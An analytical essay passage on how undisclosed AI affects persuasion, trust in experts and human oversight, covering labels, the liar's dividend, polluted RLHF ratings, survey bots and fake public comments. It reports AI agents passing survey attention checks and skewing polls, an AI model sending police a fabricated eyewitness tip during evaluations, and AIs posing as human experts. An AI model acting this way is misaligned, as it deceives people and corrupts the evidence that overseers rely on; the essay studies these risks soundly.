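*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets. On average, agreement with discounted messages, those people had been given a reason to doubt, rose by 0.08 standard deviations over time, but so did the agreement of people who had seen no message. Messages from credible sources lost about 0.2 standard deviations of their influence. The gap between credible and less credible sources therefore narrowed, mostly because people forgot their reasons to believe the credible ones. This is called a relative sleeper effect, and it harms people's ability to judge whom to trust nearly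 as much as a real increase in agreement with discounted messages would.

In an absolute sleeper effect, people come to agree more with a message they initially discounted, beyond any change in opinion that would have happened anyway. This effect appeared only when the arguments were persuasive, readers were able and motivated to think about them, and the reason for doubt came after the message and at first suppressed most of the arguments' influence. Under these conditions, agreement rose by 0.25 standard deviations. In the 11 datasets with the necessary figures, the effect was larger where fewer people remembered the reason for doubt.

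An AI label that people see before reading a message seems unlikely to meet these conditions. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy and told different groups different things about its author. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* that most participants believed the labels, but that the messages were just as persuasive with them. If a label doesn't reduce a message's influence at first, there is no lost influence to regain later.

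The conditions fit better when people find out afterwards. The tenant has a strong motive to think about dan_h's arguments, and may find them convincing before learning that dan_h is an AI. In preliminary results from 997 people, *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) reports that naming an AI in the byline made no significant difference to credibility, while revealing concealed AI use afterwards made both the article and its source less credible. The tenant might dismiss the advice on the day of the discovery but find it convincing again a few weeks later.

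Any such recovery would probably have to happen fairly soon, because the message also loses influence over time. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded within five to ten months. By then, forgetting that the source was an AI would make little difference to what most people believed.

### What a label at first sight cannot prevent

People may notice and believe an AI label but still fail to connect it with a particular claim a month later. They may also mistake an AI's idea for their own once they have put it into their own words. If the tenant repeats dan_h's advice to a neighbour, the neighbour never sees the label. Requiring disclosure at the start of a conversation doesn't solve these problems. Zindulka and colleagues recommend keeping records of AI use instead of relying on memory. A saved link to the forum thread would let the tenant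 check who had written the reply.

Labeling a message as AI-written may also reduce how much people learn from it. In an experiment with 1,500 people, *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) found that those who knew from the start that AI had written a public health message retained 17% less of its information. If the message is accurate, remembering its source correctly doesn't make up for learning less from it.

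None of this evidence directly covers what people remember about partners who hid that they were AIs. Gressel and colleagues came closest. After a week of chatting, nearly all their participants could tell which partner had been the AI, so chatting with someone for a week apparently leaves more distinctive memories than seeing a screenshot of a website. But the participants only had to choose between two partners they had just been talking to, and nobody asked them weeks later which one had told them a particular thing.

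An experiment could fill this gap by having people discuss practical questions with several partners, some of them AIs, who gave both true and false advice. One group would see from the start accurate labels showing which partners were AIs, another would learn this only afterwards, and a third would never learn it. On the same day and again weeks later, participants would judge whether each piece of advice was true and say whether a person or an AI had given it.

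If labels become less useful because people forget them, the first group's levels of trust in the two kinds of partner should move closer together over those weeks. If there is a sleeper effect, people in the second group should doubt the AIs' advice when they learn the truth and believe more of it later. The third group would show how much beliefs change without any disclosure. Because the advice would include both true and false claims, the experiment could also show whether people had become worse at telling them apart or just more willing to believe everything.

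## Effects on trust in experts

People who can't answer a question themselves often have to decide which expert to believe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two human experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track record. An undisclosed AI makes each kind of evidence less useful, some much more than others. Nobody has measured these losses, so we can only infer their size.

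Suppose dan_h tells the tenant that the landlord must return the whole deposit, but another account, claiming to belong to a housing lawyer, says the landlord may keep part of it for paint. The tenant knows no tenancy law and has to choose which account to believe.

### Arguments and agreement

Goldman describes two ways a layperson can use experts' arguments. One is to check the arguments themselves, but experts often rely on claims that only other experts can assess. The other is to judge the experts by how they argue. If one expert answers every objection and a rival can't, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too.

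AI mainly undermines the second method, because it can produce a fluent answer to any objection, whether or not the answer is sound. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) makes a point like Maynard's about fluency: a chatbot can write like a physicist without having learned the physics. Magnus was working with ChatGPT 3.5, and later models are far more accurate, but a reader still can't tell from the style which answers are right. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) cites an experiment in which reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT's scientific abstracts for genuine ones. The first method still works when the tenant can use it, since a link to the relevant law is equally useful whoever posts it.

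Agreement can be much stronger evidence than a single argument. Suppose the tenant starts with no idea who is right, and five accounts say the landlord must pay. Each is three times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. If the accounts are independent, their answers together give odds of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1 that the landlord must pay, a probability of 99.6%. If one model runs all five and gives the same answer through each, the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%.

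Goldman makes the same point with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If X has already asserted a claim, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by this ratio:

P(Y agrees, given that X asserts the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X asserts the claim and it is false)

A blind follower agrees with the guru whether a claim is true or false, so both probabilities of agreement are 1 and the agreement does not change the odds that the claim is true. The same holds for a follower who repeats only 80% of what the guru says, unless the follower is more likely to repeat true claims than false ones. Five accounts may therefore provide no more evidence than one, even if they word their advice differently and sometimes disagree.

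The tenant will rarely know whether five accounts are independent, and even a slight suspicion that they aren't makes a large difference. The table is based on two assumptions: the accounts are either all independent or all run by one model, and each source is right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question.

| Chance that one model runs all five, before they answer | Odds in favour of the claim once all five agree |
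|---|---|
| 0% | 243 to 1 |
| 1% | 70 to 1 |
| 10% | 11 to 1 |
| 50% | 4 to 1 |
| 100% | 3 to 1 |

The odds fall so quickly because five independent sources would rarely all make the same mistake, while five answers from one model would all repeat any mistake it made. This also hurts real experts. If five housing lawyers agree on a forum where readers think there is a one in ten chance that a single operator posted all five answers, their agreement loses most of its value as evidence. The odds could be below 3 to 1 if a company's bots recommend holding out regardless of the law, because their advice is then no evidence.

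Human experts often learn from the same people, so they aren't fully independent either. Goldman thinks a second expert still adds something if they did their own experiment, or looked for flaws in the first expert's reasons before agreeing. Magnus argues that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one. That may be too pessimistic when the models make different mistakes, but the tenant can't see which models run the accounts.

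### Credentials, interests and track record

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts, because a degree or licence shows that established experts were satisfied with someone's training. But anyone can claim a credential online, as an AI posing as a trauma counsellor did on r/ChangeMyView. People could always lie about their qualifications, but an AI can support the lie with convincing professional language under hundreds of names. A public register of lawyers only partly solves this problem, because readers can use it to check that a lawyer exists but not that the lawyer wrote the messages they are reading.

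An expert's interests are often among the easier things for a layperson to find out, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A layperson who consults an undisclosed AI doesn't know who runs it, and so can't take the operator's interests into account.

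Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whether to trust an expert. Most people can't predict an eclipse, but they can see whether one happens on the day an astronomer said it would. Someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still tell whether it works afterwards. When a question has thousands of possible answers, repeatedly getting it right is unlikely to be luck.

This test does not depend on the speaker being human. If dan_h has been right about deposits a hundred times, the tenant has good reason to listen. But the tenant can't easily tell whether the adviser answering now is the one who earned that record. Magnus points out that companies can change a chatbot between conversations, and that success on one topic says little about the next. ChatGPT could describe a well-known argument in the philosophy of science quite well, then get a closely related but obscure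 thesis wrong. Whoever runs dan_h could also switch to a cheaper model, or abandon the account after a few bad answers and open a new one.

Even with human experts, laypeople often can't look up a track record. Goldman gives the example of a juror, who has to judge expert witnesses by what they say in court. He hopes that a few experts with proven records can support many others by training them or vouching for them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply, questions whether this kind of evidence reliably leads laypeople to better judgements. If it doesn't, AI is worsening a method that was already unreliable.

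### The Gullible Sceptic Puzzle

Audiences seem both to believe too many falsehoods and to distrust experts too much. Simion (2024), in *Disinformation, Politically Motivated Reasoning, and Knowledge Resistance*, calls this the "Gullible Sceptic Puzzle" and rejects two common explanations.

The first is that people reject expert views that conflict with their politics. Simion objects that many experiments can't separate the effect of political loyalty from the effect of what people already believed about the issue. Someone who doubts a new study because of earlier evidence may be reasoning well, even if most people in their party share the doubt.

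The second explanation is that epistemic vigilance works badly when people have too much information. Like Shieber, Simion doubts that people have any special mechanism for vigilance, because they detect lies so poorly. People do better at this when they know the context, for example that money stopped disappearing from a bank while one employee was on holiday. But Simion argues that this is ordinary evidence, which people can use without a special mechanism. Sperber and colleagues would count using such evidence as vigilance, so the dispute is partly about what the word means.

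Simion argues that most people respond reasonably to a bad information environment, and that irrational resistance to evidence is rare. More often, people have evidence against an expert's claim or against the expert. If someone's usually reliable friends all say a vaccine is unsafe, that person has some reason to doubt the vaccine's safety, even if the friends are wrong. Simion also cites research on Black and Caribbean communities in the UK, where doubts about vaccines came largely from distrust of the health service and medical science. A history of discrimination gave people grounds for that distrust.

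Even true statements can be misleading evidence. A newsreader who says scientists disagree about climate change is strictly correct, since a few do. But viewers will reasonably assume the disagreement is large enough to be news.

In the invented forum, the tenant who trusts everyone at 0.80 trusts the AIs far too much and the people too little, despite making no mistake in reasoning.

Simion argues that irrationality is rare mainly by pointing to humanity's practical success, not by measuring how often people reason badly. Experiments in this field have found plenty of poor reasoning, such as readers' false beliefs about how AI writes. Still, if Simion is right about most cases, teaching critical thinking will help less than improving the evidence that reaches people. Simion recommends giving distrustful communities more good evidence, especially through sources they already trust.

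### Judging health and science advice

Readers tend to rate a scientist as somewhat more trustworthy than a chatbot that gives the same health information. But a source can get higher ratings without being more persuasive. Hedrih reports that in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, policy messages shifted opinion by almost ten percentage points, and labeling them as written by a human expert made them no more persuasive than labeling them as written by AI. People might pay more attention to an expert's name on medical advice than on policy messages.

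People can also reject bad health advice because of what it says. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) gave 99 Polish students a questionnaire on intellectual humility, meaning how far they accepted that their own views on health could be wrong. Each student then read one of three dialogues about exercise and mental health, without being told that GPT-4 had written it. One dialogue was accurate, one made claims such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and one claimed that electromagnetic fields from muscles realign nerve pathways.

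| Dialogue | Average credibility (1 to 7) | Correlation between humility and credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.30 | −0.04 |
| Moderately pseudoscientific | 3.73 | −0.39 |
| Strongly pseudoscientific | 3.36 | −0.46 |

Humbler students found the false dialogues less credible than other students did, but rated the accurate one about the same. They seem to have been better at telling false from accurate information, rather than more inclined to reject whatever they read. Rządeczka and colleagues are right to call this result only suggestive. Each group had only 33 students and read a single text, and the direct comparison between the accurate and the strongly false dialogue was not statistically significant. Humbler students may also have known more about health, which the researchers did not measure.

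After rating the dialogue, students guessed whether it was between two humans or between a human and an AI. About 62% correctly guessed that one speaker was an AI. These students rated the dialogue's credibility at 4.11 on average, compared with 4.18 among those who thought both speakers were human. Humility did not predict who guessed correctly, so judging the content and recognising the source seem to be separate skills. But because nobody told the students who was speaking, the experiment can't show whether humble readers would reject false claims just as firmly if they came from a named doctor.

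The false dialogues were also fairly easy to doubt. A tenant is less likely to notice that dan_h has the wrong deadline, because thirty days sounds as plausible as fourteen.

### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people who want to dismiss real evidence. Suppose the tenant sends the landlord photos showing that the flat was clean on the last day, and the landlord replies that AI could have made them. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of such a denial the "liar's dividend". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the dividend as an inference: the more common people believe fakes are, the more credible it is to call a genuine recording fake.

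Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or saw a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive. In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or a false dismissal of the story that the researchers had invented. One version of the dismissal stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents.

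When the politician dismissed written reports, the first version of the dismissal raised support by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the second raised it by 0.21. In one experiment, 44% of participants opposed the politician when he or she stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% after a dismissal. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile.

The dismissals raised support for the politician in only one of four comparisons when the evidence was video. In that comparison, from November 2022, just after an election, the politician blamed opponents for the story. The first experiments found no clear change in whether people believed the story. The last experiment used a clearer question, and belief that the politician had really made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%.

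Much of this dividend may have little to do with fakes. In the remaining experiment, politicians who called a story misinformation won more support than those who apologised, but not significantly more than those who simply denied it, which politicians could do long before deepfakes existed. Simple denials may work better now that people know about fakes, but the experiment couldn't test that.

The dismissals did not lower trust in the media compared with silence, so people could side with a politician against one story without becoming more distrustful of news in general. However, trust was already low, with only 23% to 33% of participants in the silence groups saying they trusted the media.

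Video may offer less protection against false claims that footage is fake now than it did in 2022. In a newer experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that dismissing genuine audiovisual evidence as fake may work for politicians.

In court, a false claim that evidence is fake can help a defendant even if the judges don't believe it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander who is confronted with a video of an unlawful order and says that someone cloned the voice. The prosecution may then have to spend time and money proving that the recording is genuine. The paper is a legal analysis and doesn't measure how often this happens.

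Outside court, people don't always suspect AI, even when a recording is fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) studied comments on a recording, posted in March 2024, in which Sudan's General al-Burhan seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators found that the recording was AI-generated, but only 10.3% of the comments mentioned the use of AI. Commenters mostly distrusted the post because it conflicted with their politics. Such people may welcome a claim of fakery as a reason to reject what they already disliked, which would make the liar's dividend largest among those who least need persuading. But Schiff and colleagues found that politicians who claimed fakery gained support among supporters, independents and opponents.

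### Who will still get a hearing

One forecast is that trust will move to institutions that can vouch for their speakers, such as newspapers, universities and professional bodies. Another is that newcomers and experts without credentials will lose their audience. Both could happen at once, judging by the calculation for the invented forum.

Suppose a tenants' association confirms that 60 of the forum's 80 people are real. The tenant can now trust those 60 at 0.90. The other 40 accounts are 20 people and 20 AIs, so trust in them falls from 0.80 to 0.65. If the tenant needs at least 0.75 to act on advice, the tenant stops listening to the 20 unconfirmed people, although they are as accurate as before. If the tenant needs 0.85, those 20 lose nothing, because the tenant was already ignoring everyone, and the tenant starts listening to the 60 confirmed people. Newcomers therefore lose the most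 when the stakes are moderate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly argues that once most genuine recordings carry a digital signature, people have more reason to doubt those without one.

Some evidence supports the first forecast. Worried readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* visited it more often, and people in interviews placed extra value on a known origin. Employers on Freelancer.com relied more on work histories once AI could write the cover letters. That last result also suggests trouble for newcomers, who have no work history. But the experiments on news and health advice did not measure whether unknown experts lose their audience, so the second forecast is still mostly inference.

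Trust may also move to different institutions in different communities. A professional body can't help a doctor whose patients distrust the whole profession, as Simion's example of vaccines shows. Those patients may listen to the person a local church or a neighbour recommends, whether that is a doctor or someone with no medical training.

Newcomers could still earn trust the way Goldman describes, by persuading a known expert to vouch for them or by being right about things that laypeople can check later. A good record on a forum would not prove that a newcomer was human, since the AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView earned deltas too. But if the record showed which advice had turned out to be correct, it would help the tenant tell good advisers from bad ones, human or not.

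## Effects on human oversight of AI

Suppose the tenant finds out that dan_h was an AI and that the thirty-day deadline was wrong, and complains to a consumer regulator. The regulator already has fifty similar complaints about the same deposit-claims company. Some may come from other tenants and some from a competitor's bots. The official who has to decide what to do about the AI doesn't know whom to believe, just as the tenant didn't.

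Much of the oversight of AI relies on what people say. Paid workers rate a model's answers, survey respondents say what they think of AI, users report harm, and citizens comment on proposed rules. Some of these claims can be checked without knowing whether a person made them. If a tenant complains that a chatbot misstated a legal deadline and attaches the whole conversation, an official can compare the deadline with the law, whoever sent the complaint. But a statement that people prefer one answer to another, or that residents oppose a rule, is evidence only if it comes from those people.

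### Ratings used to train models

Developers use human ratings to make language models more helpful and less harmful, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the first steps, in which workers called annotators rank several possible answers and the developer combines their rankings. Usually, the developer then trains a second program, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

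The annotators are usually paid crowdworkers or contractors, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Letting an AI do the work can raise their output and income, as *Crowd Workers Widely Use LLMs for Text Production* points out, so they have a reason to do it.

Recent studies suggest that many online workers use AI for writing tasks. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers said they had noticed AI-generated ones, including 60% of those with more than five years' experience. In a pilot study on Prolific described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question.

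Neither figure measures AI use directly. People may paste their own notes. Of the researchers who had noticed AI answers, 63.6% mentioned an AI-like writing style as a sign, but this cue often misleads readers, so the researchers may have missed many AI answers and suspected some honest workers.

Checking a worker's identity at sign-up only partly solves the problem. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in accounts at companies that hire people to train AI, so the person who passed the check may not be the one doing the work.

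These measurements cover written answers, so they don't show what share of the ratings used to train any major model came from AI. That share may be harder to estimate, because an annotator who only clicks on the better of two answers leaves no text to examine.

Bad ratings can do damage that a developer does not notice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used a program trained on ratings to pick the best of several answers. Once half the ratings were corrupted, its picks were no better than random, yet the scores it gave them kept rising. A developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the method was working.

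Errors in AI-made ratings would probably not be random. If many annotators consulted the same chatbot, their ratings might agree unusually well, and a developer might mistake that agreement for quality. A model trained on these ratings would then learn the chatbot's preferences, mislabeled as human ones. This is a prediction based on reasoning rather than a measured result.

Human ratings are also imperfect even when no AI is involved. After people chose between two texts, Wu secretly swapped their choices, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. So even if every annotator were proven to be human, their ratings might not express settled views.

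### Survey answers

Survey companies have long used trick questions to catch bots and people who aren't paying attention. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested whether an AI agent could pass them. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, played a different invented person in each trial, with an age, education, income, home state and political party. It used its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent.

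Westwood gave the agent 20 standard attention checks 300 times each, and it made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. When the agent was asked to type one number if it was human and another if it was a language model, it gave the human answer every time. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for an AI but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution.

The agent could also skew a result in a chosen direction. Without special instructions, it favoured the Republican candidate for president in 2028 in 38.3% of trials. With one sentence telling it to favour Republicans, the figure rose to 97.3%, and with the opposite instruction it fell to 1%. The party membership it reported hardly changed, so its stated background would not have revealed the manipulation.

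A few copies of such an agent could change which candidate leads a poll in a close race. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead amounts to 16 respondents, so 17 fake respondents backing the other candidate would reverse it. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed who was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign.

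These experiments show what an agent can do once it reaches a survey, but they don't show that agents can reach one. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that survey platforms also track accounts over time and look for suspicious patterns across many surveys, and an agent would have to pass these checks too. They also distinguish an agent that works alone from a person who uses a chatbot to help with an answer. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their objection doesn't depend on those ties.

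In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many respondents are AI. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents. People often failed some of the tests, which made those tests useless for finding AI. Five tests worked well. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of them, while every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one. The researchers then used these five tests on seven online platforms.

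| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The difference between the figures for Prolific and for verified people could be due to chance. The other figures are better read as upper estimates of how many respondents were AI agents, since a person at home who pastes in text can also fail the tests. An agent built by an expert who knew the tests in advance escaped detection, but it cost more to run than the survey paid.

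Respondents rated how ethical it is to use AI to fill in surveys, and the suspect answers changed the result. Those who failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. Respondents on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, therefore seemed far more accepting of the practice than people tested in person (2.33 against 0.86). Without the suspect answers, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. A regulator who used the raw figures would have overestimated public tolerance of this use of AI.

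A study by Prolific found much less AI. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The study's participants had good records on their platforms, which may explain part of the difference. Westwood notes that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and that outsiders can't test its detection tool. Prolific's researchers think most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots, because those responses were poor, while chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures.

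The psychologist Leib Litman, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, found that some survey answers that looked automated came from people in other countries who knew little English and wanted the money. Such answers are about as useless as a bot's for learning what Americans think about AI, but a rule that only requires respondents to prove they are human would not exclude them.

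### A false tip to the police

Members of the public aren't paid for the reports they send to officials, but an AI has sent one too. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Hutchinson (2026) quotes the message in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. It began "I may have information regarding this case". Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

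Anthropic had Claude invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Nobody had asked it to deceive the police. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms.

The police system marked Claude's tip as spam and never passed it to homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why, so it isn't clear whether the filter detected signs that the tip was AI-written or rejected it for being vague. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes a statement in which they stressed that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators looking for answers.

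Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. It says the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and that the company briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved. Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

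The tip seems to have done little harm to the investigation, but it matters for oversight because the police learned of it from the company almost three months later, not from their own checks. If an anonymous person had been running the AI, the police might never have found out.

The tip was about a murder, but people report harm from AI through similar forms. Suppose an office receives 100 genuine complaints about AI systems a month and has enough staff to investigate 100. If 300 false ones that look the same also arrive, and staff choose at random, they will investigate only about 25 of the genuine ones. A stricter filter would save time but would also reject some real people, especially those who write vaguely or can't attach evidence.

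A company could also try to discredit complaints against it by suggesting that bots wrote them. This would be a form of the liar's dividend, which Schiff and colleagues tested for politicians but not for companies. No one has measured whether officials have become less willing to believe complaints since AI became able to write them.

### Comments on proposed rules

The best-known flood of fake public comments was produced without conversational AI. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on repealing net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign for repeal, funded by the broadband industry, submitted about 8.5 million of the fake comments, using real people's names without their consent. One college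 student who opposed repeal submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

Agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in public comments rather than count the comments, and a legal objection is just as sound if a bot sends it. Fake comments do the most harm when officials treat their number as a sign of public opinion, or when a comment describes an experience, such as a small business owner's account of what a rule would cost. They also take up staff time. In 2017, staff could group many comments that shared the same wording. AI can word each one differently, so a single campaign may look like thousands of independent opinions.

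In June 2025, the air quality regulator for greater Los Angeles rejected two rules meant to move households away from gas heaters. More than 20,000 comments against the rules had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that when the regulator's staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, some said they had not written. It is unclear how much of the text AI produced or whether the comments changed any votes. Using people's names without permission was also the main abuse in 2017. A credential showing that a real person sent each comment would help prevent that, even if no AI were involved.

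### Reviewers who approve or reject everything

Oversight also depends on how much reviewers trust AI output, and they can fail by trusting it too much or too little. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) cites two older terms for these failures. Misuse is relying on an automated system beyond its competence, and disuse is rejecting a system that works.

Suppose an AI produces 100 outputs, of which 90 are right, and a reviewer decides which ones to use. The table compares five invented reviewers.

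| Reviewer | Right outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | Approved outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Approves 60% at random | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | none approved |
| Checks each output | 81 | 3 | 96% |
| Checks each output, but is warier | 72 | about 2 | 98% |

The first reviewer's approval is uninformative because wrong outputs get it too. The third reviewer's rejection is equally uninformative. Rejecting outputs this way prevents every error, but switching the AI off would do the same. Only the last two reviewers add information, because they approve right outputs more often than wrong ones.

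People who review AI output seem to be at risk of deferring to it too much. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, define automation bias as deferring too much to a machine, even when other information contradicts it. They argue that people trust chatbots more quickly than they trust factory machines, and that this trust is less well calibrated, because factory operators are trained and learn their machines' limits. They offer no new data for this comparison.

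*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment on people who check AI labels. In it, 410 annotators labeled texts on subjective questions, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster. Annotators adopted them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed.

Human labels made with AI help can make a model look better than it is. When Schroeder and colleagues used such labels to grade language models, the models' scores rose significantly. The labels were no longer an independent standard, because they had moved towards the answers they were meant to test.

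Because the questions were subjective, the experiment can't show whether annotators followed good suggestions more often than bad ones. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites an experiment in which seeing an AI's wrong label could make people less accurate than they were without help. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were also poor at noticing an AI's false claims, but a professional with time and the right documents might do much better.

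Asking reviewers for their judgement before showing them an AI's analysis can help protect that judgement from the AI's influence. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators judged whether an AI's answers leaked private information. They had to submit their labels and reasons before they saw an AI-generated comparison of the answers, and could then change their minds. The comparison could point out something they had missed without influencing their first judgement, which stayed on record.

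### Whether general wariness would help

These reviewers all knew they were dealing with an AI, and some still relied on it too much. The failure to recognise AI in conversation therefore has no direct effect on this part of oversight. It could have an indirect effect if people who keep hearing about hidden AI become warier in general.

That might make them better overseers. The warier reviewer in the table has the same sensitivity as the one above and differs only in response bias, but catches about 1.3 more wrong outputs while rejecting nine more right ones. This trade is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a good output. That probably isn't true for an AI that suggests headlines, but it easily could be for one that recommends drug doses or changes a bank's software.

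Wariness would help more if it made people check facts they would otherwise have accepted, since checking could also make them better at telling true claims from false ones. Experiments give only limited reason to expect this. The warning that Tulin and colleagues tested did not help people spot fake news, and the one that Spearing and colleagues tested did not clearly reduce the influence of a misleading article. Neither study tested people whose job was to check AI output and who had the time and tools to do it.

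The effect on oversight also depends on whom the overseer distrusts. An official who doubts a chatbot's answers may check them more carefully, but one who doubts that complaints about the chatbot come from real people may stop reading them. Gulati and Oliver suggest thinking of chatbots as skilled salespeople working for whoever deploys them, which encourages doubt about the chatbot but not about the people complaining. Hidden AI most directly encourages doubt about those people, because it makes every unverified complaint a little less likely to come from a person.

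The two kinds of distrust can affect oversight in opposite ways, and a survey that measures only whether people "trust AI" would not distinguish them. Researchers could give officials genuine and false complaints about an AI system, along with correct and incorrect outputs from it, and warn half of the officials that bots may have written some of the complaints. If the warning made officials check the outputs more accurately while still following up the genuine complaints, it would have improved oversight. If it mainly made them dismiss more complaints, including genuine ones, the AI system would have received less scrutiny than it should have.

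## Disclosure, labels and proof of being human

The tenant doesn't know whether dan_h is a person, and the regulator doesn't know which complaints come from tenants. An AI could tell them that it is an AI, a label could mark what it writes, or people could prove that they are human.

| Measure | Who has to act | What the listener learns | What happens if a dishonest operator ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
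| Disclosure | The company that provides the AI | The speaker is an AI | The AI still passes for a person |
| Content label | The provider, whoever posts the content, and sometimes the platform | AI produced this text or image | The content looks human-made |
| Proof of personhood | People who want others to recognise them as human, and the site that checks | One real person holds this account | The account has no credential, so readers can discount it |

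Disclosure and labels rely on the people with the most reason to deceive to cooperate, whereas proof of personhood needs only the cooperation of honest users, who have a reason to give it but are left with most of the work of proving they are human.

### The duty to disclose an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly learn they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amendments left the disclosure duty in place but gave providers of older systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that this extension does not cover the other transparency duties.

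According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), disclosure should allow people to "calibrate their trust". The guidelines cover bots on social networks. Neither a notice hidden in the terms and conditions nor calling the bot an "assistant" is enough. The AI must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks, which none of the models that Gressel and colleagues questioned in 2025 did. Where the risk of misleading people is higher, as with legal advice, the Commission expects repeated reminders, which might also help people who would otherwise forget the source.

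The guidelines say that AI agents should also disclose on whose behalf they are acting. Dan_h would then have to introduce himself as an AI working for a deposit-claims company. This would help the tenant more than knowing only that dan_h isn't human, because it reveals a motive. But the guidelines are not binding, and Article 50 only requires telling people that they are interacting with an AI.

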